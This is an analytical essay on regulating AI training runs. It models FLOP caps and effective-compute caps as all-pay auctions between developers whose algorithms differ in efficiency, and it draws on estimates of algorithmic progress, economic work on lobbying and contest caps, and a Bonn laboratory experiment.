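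Better algorithms have the opposite effect. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even with no limit on the pace of its research. In that case, the cap would most restrict the less efficient developer. If A can train a leading model with 10²⁶ operations and *k* is 2, B would need 2 × 10²⁶ to match it, so the cap would stop B without restricting A.

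Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments and for generating data. A cap on individual training runs does not limit compute used for those purposes.

### How fast efficiency improves

Differences in efficiency between developers can also be estimated from the speed of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve quickly, a developer only a few months behind needs far more compute for the same result. Published estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

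Several estimates are at the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: a halving of the required compute every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold a year; a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and about 3-fold a year from a study of what it costs to run open models. The shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' data is 7.5-fold in a little over a year and a half, or about 3.4-fold a year. According to their coefficients, though, all of this progress occurred between the first and second of their three periods.

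Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of about 6-fold. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then separated compute from algorithms in two steps:

1. They took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so the differences in capability show what compute alone buys. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.
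2. They subtracted the contribution of compute from the scores of frontier models and measured how fast the rest was rising. It rose by 0.297 points a year, which is worth a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6, in compute.

A modest change in the compute slope changes the estimate a lot, because the slope is the divisor in an exponent. The Llama 2 family has a slope of 0.20, which gives about 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family has a slope of 0.12, which gives about 20-fold. Each family has only four models. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold a year.

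The highest estimates instead measure how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already achieved. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the median reduction across capability levels is 16-fold a year, despite the title. The author forecasts a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

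Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier. A later developer knows that the result is possible and can often train on the outputs of a stronger model, whose compute isn't counted in the later developer's total. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their data for that reason. MIRI's measure also includes post-training gains, which estimates based on pretraining loss leave out. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered the benchmark-based figure an overestimate for several reasons, none of which applied to the analysis of pretraining.

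Two further problems affect nearly all these estimates. First, algorithmic gains can depend on the scale of training, as Gundlach and colleagues found, but most of the statistical models assume that they do not. Second, selection effects can bias a regression, which underestimates algorithmic progress if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, because it attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute, and overestimates progress if the best algorithms are in small models. Relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

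### From months behind to an efficiency ratio

If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year and developer B is *t* months behind developer A in algorithms, then

*k* = *r*^(*t*/12)

| B's lag in algorithms | *k* at 3-fold a year | *k* at 6-fold | *k* at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 months | 2.1 | 3.3 | 15 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 60 |

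The worked examples use *k* = 2, which corresponds to a lag of seven to eight months if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, four to five months at 6-fold, and two months at 60-fold. The lower rates seem the better guide for two developers training frontier models under the same cap, since the 60-fold rate applies to imitating earlier models with little compute.

The lag in the formula is a lag in algorithms, which can differ from the lag in finished models' capabilities. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten most capable models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 points a year, so the tenth model was about four months behind the first. But part of that advance came from growing compute. At their slope, 0.2 points corresponds to a factor of about 3.3 in effective compute, whereas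 four months of algorithmic progress at 6-fold a year gives a factor of only 1.8. *k* would be 3.3 if the two developers had used the same number of operations, but it could be 1 if the trailing developer had used less than a third as many. In the second case, a FLOP cap that brought both to the same count would remove the gap.

Converting an efficiency gap into a time lag can give implausible results. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, Magic's 48-fold advantage on private code would put DeepSeek more than two years behind, which is hard to believe of a leading open-weight developer. Companies' different choices about data and design can create larger gaps than any plausible delay in learning one another's techniques would.

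### Where the advantage comes from

A company's measured efficiency includes the quality of its training data, and Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. A FLOP cap works the same way in either case, because cleaner data and a better optimiser both raise the effective compute a developer can reach. But an advantage in data may last longer, since a rival can copy a published technique within months while it may never get access to a private collection of code. If an agreement froze research on training algorithms, as MIRI's governance team proposes, *k* could still change as companies improved their data.

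Some of the measured efficiency also comes from other models, including other companies' models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of "teacher models" as part of the secret sauce, and the two developers at the top of their ranking, Microsoft and Nvidia, both used them. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on data written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model that completed the 50-fold reduction described above, by cutting down a larger Nvidia model and training the result to imitate the original. The study's compute formula multiplies a model's own parameters by its training tokens, so it leaves out the compute that went into the teachers.

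Many of the 809 models are also adaptations of someone else's. For those without their own training-data figure, the researchers used the base model's. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models come from just 211 base models. If the study credits an adapted model to the small developer that released it, that developer appears about as efficient as the company that did the pretraining. Because small developers are the baseline for the ranking, this would make the large companies' advantages look smaller than they are.

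A developer can also lose efficiency that it gained from another developer's models. If B had been training on the outputs of A's models and A stopped offering those models to the public, B's next model might be less efficient than its last, and *k* would rise even if B's own methods stayed the same.

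## A FLOP cap in a winner-take-all contest

Suppose developers A and B are in an all-pay auction for a single prize worth *v* to each, which goes to whichever trains with more effective compute. Each knows how efficient the other is, and each chooses how much to spend without seeing the other's choice.

The example keeps the earlier prize of 100, cost of 1 per unit of operations, and *k* = 2. A unit of effective compute therefore costs 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The derivation below applies the standard methods economists have used to solve similar contests in lobbying, elections and military strategy, but it is not a published result.

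### Without a cap

Neither developer can settle on a fixed training size. If A always trained to 60 units of effective compute, B would train to 61 and win, so A would go to 62, and so on up to 100, where B would do better to drop out. A could then win with very little compute, which would tempt B back in. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan, both therefore choose at random from a range of sizes. Real companies don't set their budgets at random, but a rival that cannot see the reasons for a budget faces much the same uncertainty.

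The odds can be worked out in four steps:

1. B will never spend more than 100, because that is all the prize is worth. A can beat a run of that size with slightly more than 50 units of operations, so it can guarantee itself a profit of about 50, or *v* − *v*/*k* in general.
2. B must stay out some of the time. If it always entered, A's smallest runs would almost always lose, and A would drop them in favour of the guaranteed 50. B's smallest runs would then be hopeless too. Staying out earns B nothing, and B would never choose it if entering earned more, so B's expected profit is zero.
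3. For B to break even on every size of run, a run that costs *e* must win with probability *e*/*v*. This holds if A's effective compute is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100.
4. A tiny run by A wins only when B stays out. A will choose such runs only if they are worth as much as the guaranteed 50, so B must stay out half the time, or with probability 1 − 1/*k*. Otherwise B chooses evenly from the same range as A.

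B therefore enters with probability 1/*k* and wins half the time when it does. A wins with probability 1 − 1/(2*k*), or 75%. On average, each developer spends *v*/(2*k*), or 25, and together they spend *v*/*k*, or 50.

In *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, Vu and Loiseau (2021) solved a more general auction in which one bidder's resources may be more effective and either bidder may have a head start. If neither bidder has a head start and each of B's operations is worth 1/*k* of A's, their formulas give the same strategies and the same profit for A.

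### With a cap

Now suppose neither developer may perform more than 40 units of operations. B can reach at most 40 units of effective compute. A can beat that with slightly more than 20 units of operations, for a profit of about 80, or *v* − *C*/*k*. Any further training would cost A money without improving its chances.

B's expected profit is still zero, for the same reason as before, so a run that costs B 10 must win 10% of the time and a run that costs 40 must win 40% of the time. A therefore uses less than 40 units of effective compute 40% of the time, choosing an amount uniformly at random between 0 and 40. The other 60% of the time, A trains to just above 40, which is more than B can reach.

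A tiny run by A still wins only when B stays out, but it now has to be worth 80 to A. B must therefore stay out 80% of the time, or with probability 1 − *C*/(*kv*) in general. When B enters, it picks a run size uniformly between 0 and 40. Its average run is 20, which beats A 20% of the time. B enters 20% of the time and wins 20% of those contests, so its overall chance of winning is 4%, or *C*²/(2*kv*²) in general.

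A spends 20 60% of the time and an average of 10 the rest of the time, so its expected spending is 16. B spends an average of 20 when it enters, and its expected spending is 4. The total is 20, or *C*/*k*. Subtracting A's expected spending of 16 from its expected winnings of 96 gives the profit of 80.

| FLOP cap | A's chance of winning | B stays out | Total expected outlay | A's expected profit | Most operations A uses |
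|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 84% | 60% | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 91% | 70% | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 96% | 80% | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 20 | 99% | 90% | 10 | 90 | 10 |

The cap hurts B's chances because B can offset A's better algorithms only by using more compute. A could reach 80 units of effective compute with its allowance of 40, but it stops at about half of that, so the cap constrains only B. Lowering the cap by one unit raises A's profit by 1/*k*. A leading developer's support for a strict FLOP cap is therefore weak evidence that the cap would reduce its profit.

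A's profit rises by 30 when the regulator introduces the cap of 40. Of this, 21 comes from winning more often and 9 from spending less. B's expected profit is zero with or without the cap, but the cap removes most of its chance of winning.

In economics, the discouragement effect is a weak contestant's tendency to give up. *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which bid caps and tie-breaking rules that helped the weaker side reduced this effect. But a FLOP cap helps the stronger side, and B stays out four times in five with the cap, up from half the time without it.

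### Lobbyists and a politician with a favourite

The closest published counterpart is a model of campaign money in *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions* (Pastine and Pastine, 2009). Two lobbyists want opposite decisions from the same politician, and each makes a contribution that the politician keeps whatever the outcome. The politician prefers one lobbyist's policy, so the other lobbyist wins only by giving at least a certain amount more. This margin measures the strength of the preference.

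A cap on contributions limits both lobbyists to the same amount, but it never constrains the favourite. If the cap is 40 and the rival must give 20 more than the favourite to win, the favourite can guarantee a win by giving slightly more than 20, because the rival cannot give more than 40. Pastine and Pastine prove that tightening a cap that already binds always raises the favourite's chance of winning and reduces total expected contributions. A FLOP cap has the same two effects in the compute contest.

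Introducing a cap can have a different effect from tightening one. This happens when the favourite values the decision less than the rival does, and the politician's preference is too mild to make up the difference. Suppose the rival values the decision at 100, the favourite values it at 60, and the required margin is 20. Their formulas then give:

| Cap on each contribution | Favourite's chance of winning | Total expected contributions |
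|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 68 |
| Just under 80 | 50% | 80 |
| 40 | 90% | 24 |
| 20 or less | 100% | 0 |

With no cap, the rival has the advantage. The favourite will never give more than 60, so the rival can secure the decision with slightly more than 80 and still come out ahead. A cap just under 80 removes that option. The favourite can now guarantee a win, bids more aggressively, and becomes as likely to win as the rival. Total contributions rise from 68 to 80, the opposite of what a campaign-finance reformer would want. They fall only as the cap gets tighter.

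Hart (2016), in *Allocation Games with Caps*, studied all-pay auctions in which bidders have different caps and also found that caps can raise total spending considerably. A common FLOP cap sets unequal limits on effective compute, 80 for A and 40 for B. *All-pay auctions with asymmetric effort constraints* proves that when effort comes in discrete steps, a player with a higher limit than everyone else is the only one with a positive expected profit, however much the others value winning.

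In the AI race, B would be in the rival's position if it valued the prize more than *k* times as highly as A did. B would then have the advantage without a cap, despite its worse algorithms, and a FLOP cap low enough to stop B outspending A would give the advantage to A. When both value the prize equally, A already has the advantage without a cap, so a cap doesn't shift it from one developer to the other. In the running example, a cap of 99 would change almost nothing.

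In the lobbying model, a cap can affect the contest even when few contributions come close to it. Other researchers had argued that US contribution limits did not bind, because only 4% of contributions from political action committees to congressional candidates were at or near the maximum. Pastine and Pastine reply that few contributions would be at the limit even if it were severe, since the favourite stops short of it and the rival has a negligible chance of giving exactly the maximum. The same would be true of a FLOP cap. In the example, A's runs cluster at half the cap and B usually doesn't train at all. A regulator would therefore find hardly any runs close to 40, the cap, even though the cap had cut B's chance of winning from 25% to 4%.

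### Fixed and proportional advantages

The favourite's advantage in the lobbying model is a fixed amount, while algorithmic efficiency multiplies whatever a developer spends. Pastine and Pastine expected their results to hold for advantages that multiply contributions, as long as the favoured side could still win with a smaller contribution. The calculation above matches their expectation for developers who value the prize equally.

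The two kinds of advantage differ most under very strict caps. In the lobbying example, a cap of 20 ends the contest because the rival can no longer overcome the politician's preference. With a purely proportional advantage, B always has some chance of winning, but that chance shrinks with the square of the cap, so halving the cap from 40 to 20 reduces it from 4% to 1%.

AI developers can have fixed advantages too. Vu and Loiseau give the example of companies that already own useful technology when a research contest begins. If a cap counts only operations performed after it takes effect, a strong model trained earlier might give a developer this kind of advantage.

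Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, show how to calculate each contestant's expected profit without working out anyone's strategy, which makes it easy to see how the two kinds of advantage combine. The calculation uses each contestant's reach, the highest score they are both able and willing to achieve. In a contest for one prize, the contestant with the highest reach earns, on average, the value of the prize minus the cost of matching the second-highest reach, and everyone else averages zero. Under the cap of 40, A can reach 80 and B can reach 40. Matching 40 costs A 20, which leaves the profit of 80 found above.

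One of their applications is an election with a spending limit. The incumbent starts ahead because voters know the name, while a charismatic challenger gains more support from each dollar. A moderate limit favours the challenger, but a very strict one favours the incumbent, because the challenger cannot spend enough to overcome the head start.

The same could happen with compute. Suppose B, the less efficient developer, owns an older model worth 30 units of effective compute that A cannot use. Under a cap of 40, B can reach 70 and A can reach 80, so A still has the advantage, though its profit falls to 65. Under a cap of 20, B can reach 50 and A only 40, so B has the advantage. With *k* = 2, the advantage switches at a cap of 30. A very strict cap might therefore favour whichever company had the best model when it took effect, even if another company had better algorithms. If the company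 with the better algorithms also owns the better model, a strict cap helps it on both counts.

### Uncertainty about efficiency

The model assumes that both developers know *k*, which is unrealistic given how imprecise the estimates are. However, A doesn't need the exact number. If A is sure only that *k* is at least 1.6, just over 25 units of operations will always take it past B's limit, for a profit of about 75. If A knows only that its algorithms are better than B's, it can still guarantee a win and a profit of 60 by using its full allowance of 40. Without a cap, A would also have to know how much B was willing to spend.

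This guarantee no longer holds if neither developer knows which of them is more efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic may be in that position, since the estimates by Mertens and colleagues are too close and too imprecise to show which is more efficient.

Each company would then know its own efficiency and have to guess the other's. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, Amann and Leininger (1996) proved that an all-pay auction between two bidders with private information has exactly one equilibrium, and showed how it approximates the equilibrium with full information. Each bidder makes a definite bid based on what it knows, without randomising, and its rival cannot predict the bid without knowing that information.

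A cap may also affect spending differently when information is private. Pastine and Pastine cite work by Gavious and co-authors in which a stricter cap can increase expected spending, so the fall in total spending from 50 to 20 may not hold in that case.

Both developers may also be unsure of the rule for awarding the prize, because they don't know how customers will judge their models. A buyer might care about coding, price or reliability, none of which follows exactly from effective compute. When Pastine and Pastine wrote, they knew of no research on how this shared uncertainty affects an all-pay auction.

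### A prize that grows with the lead

A stops at 20 units of operations only because a bigger lead earns it nothing. That assumption may be the least realistic one for AI, since a much better model could attract more customers, command a higher price or speed up the developer's own research.

Suppose the prize is 100 plus 0.75 for each unit of effective compute by which the winner leads. Each extra unit of operations costs A 1 and adds two units to its lead, which raises the prize by 1.5. A therefore trains up to the cap. This gives it 80 units of effective compute, far more than B can reach, so B stays out. A collects 160, spends 40 and profits by 120. Total spending and the best model's effective compute are both twice what they were with a fixed prize.

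The cap now constrains A as well. Tightening it from 40 to 20 would reduce A's profit from 120 to 110, so A would no longer want a stricter cap. B would still have no chance of winning under either cap.

In general, A trains to the cap if each extra unit of effective compute adds more than 1/*k* to the prize. Most of the theory excludes this case. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) lets the prize depend on how hard both sides compete, but assumes that extra effort raises a bidder's costs faster than it raises the value of winning. The payoff theorem in Pastine and Pastine's later paper relies on a similar assumption.

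Economists who model the AI race disagree about how much of the prize goes to the winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence as nearly winner-take-all. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and both can earn money at the same time. A company that is already ahead still gains by going further, at least until the growing risk of a disaster outweighs the extra profit. If this second model describes the market better, A would probably use more of its allowance than the winner-take-all model predicts, perhaps all of it.

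### Nearly equal developers

If A and B are exactly equal in efficiency, both train up to a cap of 40 and tie. Each spends 40 for an even chance at a prize worth 100, so its expected profit is 10. A developer that trained any less would be certain to lose. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, found the same outcome for lobbyists whose money is equally effective, when the cap is low enough.

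If A has even the slightest advantage, the outcome changes abruptly. A can break the tie at almost no extra cost, so training to the cap no longer gives B an even chance of winning.

| Efficiency ratio *k* | B's chance, no cap | B's chance, cap of 40 | Total outlay, no cap | Total outlay, cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| Just above 1 | 50% | 8% | 100 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 42% | 7% | 83 | 33 |
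| 2 | 25% | 4% | 50 | 20 |

B's chance under the cap falls from 50% to 8% as soon as *k* exceeds 1, and A's expected profit rises from 10 to 60. Doubling A's efficiency after that lowers B's chance by only another four percentage points. Without a cap, B's chance declines smoothly as *k* rises.

The jump comes from the tie-breaking rule. If A won every tie at *k* = 1, B would have the same 8% chance even with identical algorithms. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, found that each tie-breaking rule in Che and Gale's contest leads to different equilibria.

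When A is more efficient, the tie-breaking rule hardly matters, because A can avoid a tie by going slightly past 40 units of effective compute. If A stopped at exactly 40 and a coin toss settled ties, B could match it, win 70% of the time and make an expected profit of 30. Pastine and Pastine note in a later paper that when amounts can vary continuously, there is no smallest number above 40, so A has no exact best choice. They solve this by requiring the weaker side to stay strictly below its limit. In practice, a developer can avoid the tie by adding a few operations.

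A tiny advantage probably would not matter so much in a real market. With the loss exponent of −0.05 used earlier, 1.2 times the effective compute lowers reducible loss by only about 0.9%. Many customers would not notice, and those who did might still choose on price.

Suppose customers can tell two models apart only when one has at least 1.5 times the effective compute of the other. A developer with *k* = 1.2 could not shut its rival out, even if it used its whole allowance. With *k* = 2, A could still shut its rival out, but it would need 30 units of operations instead of 20, and its guaranteed profit would fall from 80 to 70.

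## An effective-compute cap in the same contest

Under the FLOP cap, developer A could guarantee a win by training slightly past anything B could reach. An effective-compute cap, *M*, prevents this by limiting both developers to the same maximum effective compute, again measured in the operations B would need.

### A theorem about lobbyists

Che and Gale solved this contest in 1998 for two lobbyists who compete for a political prize, such as a government contract, and differ only in how much they value it. A coin toss settles ties. If the higher value is *v*₁, the lower is *v*₂ and the cap on contributions is *m*, the theorem has two parts:

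- When *m* is between *v*₂/2 and *v*₂, the cap changes neither lobbyist's chance of winning, nor the total they can be expected to contribute.
- When *m* is below *v*₂/2, both contribute exactly *m* and each wins half the time.

Developers A and B value the prize equally but pay different amounts for the same effective compute. This is mathematically equivalent to a contest between lobbyists who value the prize differently. If A trains to an effective compute of *x*, its expected profit is *v* times its chance of winning, minus *x*/*k*. Multiplying this profit by *k* doesn't change which choice is best, and it gives *kv* times A's chance of winning, minus *x*, which is the expected profit of a lobbyist who values the prize at *kv*. In the running example, A therefore behaves like a lobbyist who values the prize at 200, B behaves like one who values it at 100, and *M* is the cap on contributions.

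Che and Gale found that a cap below *v*₂/2 lowers the total benefit to society, because the prize goes more often to the lobbyist who values it less. That loss can't occur between A and B, who value the prize equally, so the only possible loss in their case is extra spending.

Che and Gale also suggest that limiting each company's research and development spending could raise total spending. That follows if the companies differ in how much they want to win. If they differ in efficiency instead, a common spending limit works like a FLOP cap, reducing total spending and helping the stronger company.

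### A loose cap

In the running example, the first part of the theorem covers caps between 50 and 100. Under a cap of 70, A trains to 70 in 60% of cases and otherwise picks a size at random between 0 and 40. B stays out half the time, as it would with no cap. It trains to 70 in 30% of cases and picks a size between 0 and 40 in the other 20%.

Neither developer ever chooses a run size between 40 and 70. A run of 70, the cap, costs only a little more than one of 65, and no rival can beat it, so runs just below the cap are poor value. The developers choose runs at the cap instead, which exactly offsets the cut in runs that would have exceeded it. A still wins 75% of the time, and total outlay is still 50.

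A regulator who judged this cap by how many runs reached it would overestimate its effect, since most of A's runs would be at the limit. The FLOP cap of 40 had a far larger effect, although hardly any runs came near it.

### A cap of 40

The outcome changes abruptly at a cap of 50. Below that, B can train to the cap, expect A to do the same, and still come out ahead on average, because an even chance at a prize of 100 is worth more than the run costs. A cannot exceed the cap and is certain to lose if it trains any less, so both developers train to the cap every time.

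With *M* = 40, B spends 40 and A spends 20.

| Rule | A's chance of winning | A's expected outlay | B's expected outlay | Total expected outlay | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 75% | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| FLOP cap of 40 | 96% | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Effective-compute cap of 40 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The effective-compute cap of 40 makes the odds even, but total spending is higher than with no cap because B now always trains at full size instead of staying out half the time.

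Total spending under any cap *M* below 50 is *M* + *M*/*k*, or 1.5*M* when *k* = 2. This is less than the uncapped total of 50 only when *M* is below 33.3, or below *v*/(*k* + 1) in general.

| Effective-compute cap | A's chance of winning | Total expected outlay | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 50 and 100 | 75% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Just under 50 | 50% | 75 | 25 | 0 |
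| 40 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 33.3 | 50% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 50% | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Comparing the two kinds of cap at the same number is reasonably fair, because the best model has at most about 40 units of effective compute under either one. Under the FLOP cap, A has no reason to go much past 40 and sometimes does a smaller run, so the best model averages 32.5 units. The average is exactly 40 under the effective-compute cap and about 58 with no cap.

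### Which cap each developer prefers

A expects a profit of 80 under the FLOP cap and 30 under the effective-compute cap, so it prefers the FLOP cap. B prefers the effective-compute cap, which raises its expected profit from zero to 10. These preferences don't depend on the cap being set at 40. When *k* = 2, any FLOP cap below 100 gives A more than 50, and no effective-compute cap gives it more than 50. B's expected profit is zero under every FLOP cap.

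A would also rather have no cap than an effective-compute cap below 50, at least when *k* is 2 or more. If *k* is 1.2, however, the rough figure for OpenAI and Anthropic given earlier, A's expected profit without a cap is only 16.7, because a nearly equal rival forces it to spend heavily. An effective-compute cap below 40 would give A a higher expected profit, even though A would win less often. A leading company with a small lead might therefore support a strict effective-compute cap out of self-interest.

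Once an effective-compute cap is below 50, lowering it further benefits both developers, because each still has an even chance of winning but spends less on compute.

Suppose a company has to choose between the two caps before it knows whether it will be A or B. If it thinks both outcomes are equally likely, its expected profit is 40 under the FLOP cap and 20 under the effective-compute cap. It would choose the FLOP cap unless it was very worried about ending up as B.

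For a given limit on the best model, the regulator has to choose between equal odds and lower spending. A much lower effective-compute cap would achieve both. With a cap of 13.3, the odds are even and total spending is 20, which is what developers spend under the FLOP cap of 40, but the best model has only a third as much effective compute. A regulator who wants to slow AI development might welcome that, but one who wants the benefits of better models would not.

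Lower spending matters if the race wastes money. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions and estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. It warns that debt and specialised hardware would make a bust worse. Most of that investment is in data centres, which companies also use to run models for customers, so a cap on training would reduce only part of it.

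### Who wins a tie

The even odds depend on using a coin toss to break ties. In a market, customers would choose between two equally good models, and they might favour the better-known company.

Szech solved Che and Gale's contest for every possible tie-breaking rule. If A wins all ties, the results are exactly those of the FLOP cap. At a cap of 40, A wins 96% of the time and expects a profit of 80. A smaller bias makes less difference. As long as A wins fewer than 60% of ties, B still does best by training to 40, because its chance of winning is worth more than the run costs, and the tie-break then decides the contest. Under a stricter cap, B spends less and so can tolerate more bias. At a cap of 20, B would keep training even if A won nearly 80% of ties.

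Szech found that total bids are highest when the weaker side, here B, has a moderate advantage in ties and the cap is fairly loose. In the running example, B would win two-thirds of ties and the cap would be 66.7. Both developers would train to the cap and together spend 100, the whole value of the prize.

A regulator's error can also break the tie. If *k* is 2 but the regulator thinks it is 1.9, A can perform 21 operations and reach 42 units of effective compute. B can still reach only 40, so A is back in the position it had under the FLOP cap. If the regulator thinks *k* is 2.1, A can reach only 38. B can then guarantee a win and expects a profit of about 62, while A expects none. The contest model exaggerates the danger of errors this small, as it does with other tiny advantages, because customers would probably treat the two AI models as tied. They would be more likely to notice the gap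 created by a larger error.

### More than two developers

With no cap, only the two strongest contestants bid, but Che and Gale show that a strict cap can bring in others. Suppose a third developer is only slightly less efficient than B. Under an effective-compute cap of 40, still only two developers compete, though the third might take B's place. Under a cap of 30, all three train to the cap, because a one-in-three chance at 100 is worth more than 30. Total outlay is then about 75, whereas the same cap would have reduced it to 45 with only two developers.

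Lowering the cap further may therefore save less than the regulator hopes. Under a cap of 10, nine developers could find it worthwhile to train, at a total cost of about 85. This assumes that eight developers are nearly equal in efficiency and pay only operating costs to enter. In reality, developers would also need researchers and data, which would keep many of them out.

Whether a cap can raise total spending depends on the model. In *Bid Caps in Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2016) studied contests with many contestants and many prizes, and found that no cap can increase total bids when each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last. They attribute the difference to the opponents each contestant faces. Two unequal rivals face opponents of different strength, so lowering a cap slightly can bring the weaker one in all at once. In a large contest, everyone faces nearly the same competitors,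 so a small change in the cap has a small effect. The published version, *Bid caps in large contests* (2019), adds that a strictly enforced cap always reduces total costs in large contests.

Private information can have a similar effect. In *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela found that a cap does not raise the average bid if costs rise in proportion to bids and contestants know their own abilities but not their rivals'. A cap can raise the average bid if costs rise faster than bids and there are enough contestants. In *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023) found that total bids are highest without a cap when the highest bidder isn't certain to win.

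A race between two or three unequal companies at the frontier is closer to Che and Gale's model than to Olszewski and Siegel's model of a large contest. But the prediction that spending rises is less secure than the prediction that the odds become more equal, which holds in both models. In the large contest, contestants above a certain strength all bid the cap and have equal chances at the better prizes.

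### Caps that developers can exceed

In the analysis so far, no developer can exceed the cap at any price. The economists Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein (2006) objected that real caps are rarely so rigid. Ehud Barak's party won the 1999 Israeli election and then had to pay a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign-finance law, including the spending cap. Baseball and basketball teams in the United States can exceed their salary caps if they pay a "luxury tax".

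Kaplan and Wettstein found that a cap of this kind does not change the odds of winning or expected total spending, including penalties. They treat contestants as choosing how much to pay in total rather than how much to bid. If both face the same prices and penalties, whoever pays more still wins, so neither has a reason to change what it pays. Part of that money now goes to penalties, so the bids are smaller.

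That argument assumes that the same bid costs both contestants the same, which isn't true of A and B. Che and Gale replied with a model of contestants whose costs differ, in which the effect of a penalty depends on whether it narrows the gap between them.

Suppose the effective-compute limit is 40, so A may perform 20 operations and B 40, but either may go over if it pays a penalty. If the penalty is 1 for each extra operation, A pays half as much as B for the same excess in effective compute. Its advantage stays in proportion, and the odds don't change. If the penalty is 1 for each extra unit of effective compute, both pay the same for the same excess. This is relatively harder on A, whose training costs were lower to begin with. Che and Gale's formulas give:

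| Rule | B's chance of winning | Expected spending on training | Expected penalties | Total expected outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 25% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Penalty per extra operation | 25% | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Penalty per extra unit of effective compute | 36% | 49 | 16 | 65 |
| Rigid effective-compute cap of 40 | 50% | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A regulator that wanted to use fines to help B would therefore have to base them on effective compute. A simple charge for excess operations would reduce training but leave A's advantage intact. Under either penalty, the largest run either developer would choose falls from 100 units of effective compute to 70.

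Developers may also get around a cap by using more of an input it doesn't count. Che and Gale consider lobbyists who replace capped money with uncapped effort. If the stronger lobbyist relies more on money, the cap hurts that lobbyist more, which narrows the gap between them and raises total costs.

For AI developers, the uncapped effort could be reinforcement learning, which a limit based on pretraining loss does not cover. If A is better than B at pretraining but no better at reinforcement learning, the cap would help B. If A is twice as efficient at both, the cap would not change the odds or total outlay, however accurately the regulator measured pretraining.

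### A laboratory test

Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech tested caps and tie-breaking rules in *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants*. They split 240 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn evenly across five versions of an all-pay auction. The prize was worth 180 "Talers" (three euros) to the stronger player in each pair and 60 Talers (one euro) to the weaker one, and everyone knew both values. Participants played 40 rounds against changing opponents and switched roles after 20. The experimenters then paid them for four randomly chosen rounds.

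These values correspond to two developers who both value the prize at 60, one of them three times as efficient as the other. A cap on bids therefore represents an effective-compute cap, and no version of the experiment represents a FLOP cap.

The table compares the theory's predictions with average bids in the second half of each role, after players had time to learn. The cap of 200 was too high to matter.

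| Cap | Who wins ties | Weaker player's bid: predicted / observed | Stronger player's bid: predicted / observed | Total: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Even chance | 10 / 12.4 | 30 / 33.3 | 40 / 45.7 |
| 53 | Even chance | 10 / 17.5 | 30 / 35.2 | 40 / 52.8 |
| 29 | Even chance | 29 / 20.2 | 29 / 25.2 | 58 / 45.4 |
| 53 | Weaker player, 5 times in 6 | 47 / 26.1 | 33.3 / 25.7 | 80.3 / 51.9 |
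| 53 | Weaker player, always | 45.2 / 31.2 | 23.4 / 27.0 | 68.6 / 58.2 |

The strict cap of 29 led the weaker players to raise their average bid from 12.4 to 20.2. But the stronger players cut their bids by more than the theory predicted, and the total hardly changed. The theory had predicted that it would rise from 40 to 58.

Total bids correspond to total effective compute, and a developer with *k* = 3 pays only a third as much for each unit. Dividing the stronger players' bids by three gives total spending of 23.5 without an effective-compute cap and 28.6 with the strict one. By this measure, the cap raised spending by about 22%, while the theory predicts that spending would nearly double. The experimenters did not test this figure for statistical significance.

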